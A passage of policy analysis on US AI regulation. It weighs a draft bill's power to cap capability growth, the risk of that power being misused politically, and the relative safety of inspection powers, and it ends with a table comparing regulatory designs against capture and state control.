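The SAFE draft would create the most ambitious power in any of these proposals by letting Commerce's testing centre require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the centre ban fully automated AI research. No developer can safely slow down alone, so a common limit could let them slow down together, which no charter or voluntary promise can do.

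The same power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow would be easy to misuse. A limit hurts the leading developer most even if it applies to everyone, and officials could set it to hold back a company the president disliked while a friendlier rival caught up. A judge would see a general rule with a plausible safety reason. Published criteria would help less with such a limit than with a ban on a single model, because there is no agreed way to measure the pace of capability growth.

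Powers to obtain information are safer to grant. Officials who can inspect, test and publish may leak a secret or embarrass a company, but they can't take its product away. These powers also make the stronger ones less dangerous, since a court can't judge whether an emergency order is justified unless someone other than the company and the president has seen the evidence. This favours building the testing agency first and giving it, from the start, a narrow power to stop models. Congress will probably grant too much power if it waits for an emergency before granting any.

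| Design | Against regulatory capture | Against state control | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator that can block models | Strong with its own testers and steady funding | Weak without separate limits | A president directs it at a disliked company, or Congress underfunds it |
| Rules based on company size | Some help, because thresholds are harder to game | Little, and officials can inspect more | Duties are weak, or a small developer builds a dangerous model |
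| Licensed private inspectors | Weak if developers choose and pay them, better if the government assigns them | Some help, though officials control the licences | Inspectors compete to be lenient or see only what developers show them |
| Limits on government orders | None, and harmful if the bar is too high | Strong if courts act quickly | Officials use another statute or an unrecorded threat |
| Company charters and trusts | Little | Some help, since officials can't dismiss the directors | Staff, founders or investors overrule the guardians |
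| Several bodies with power to object | Good if each has its own information | Good if some lie outside the president's control | All rely on the same evidence, or their orders conflict |
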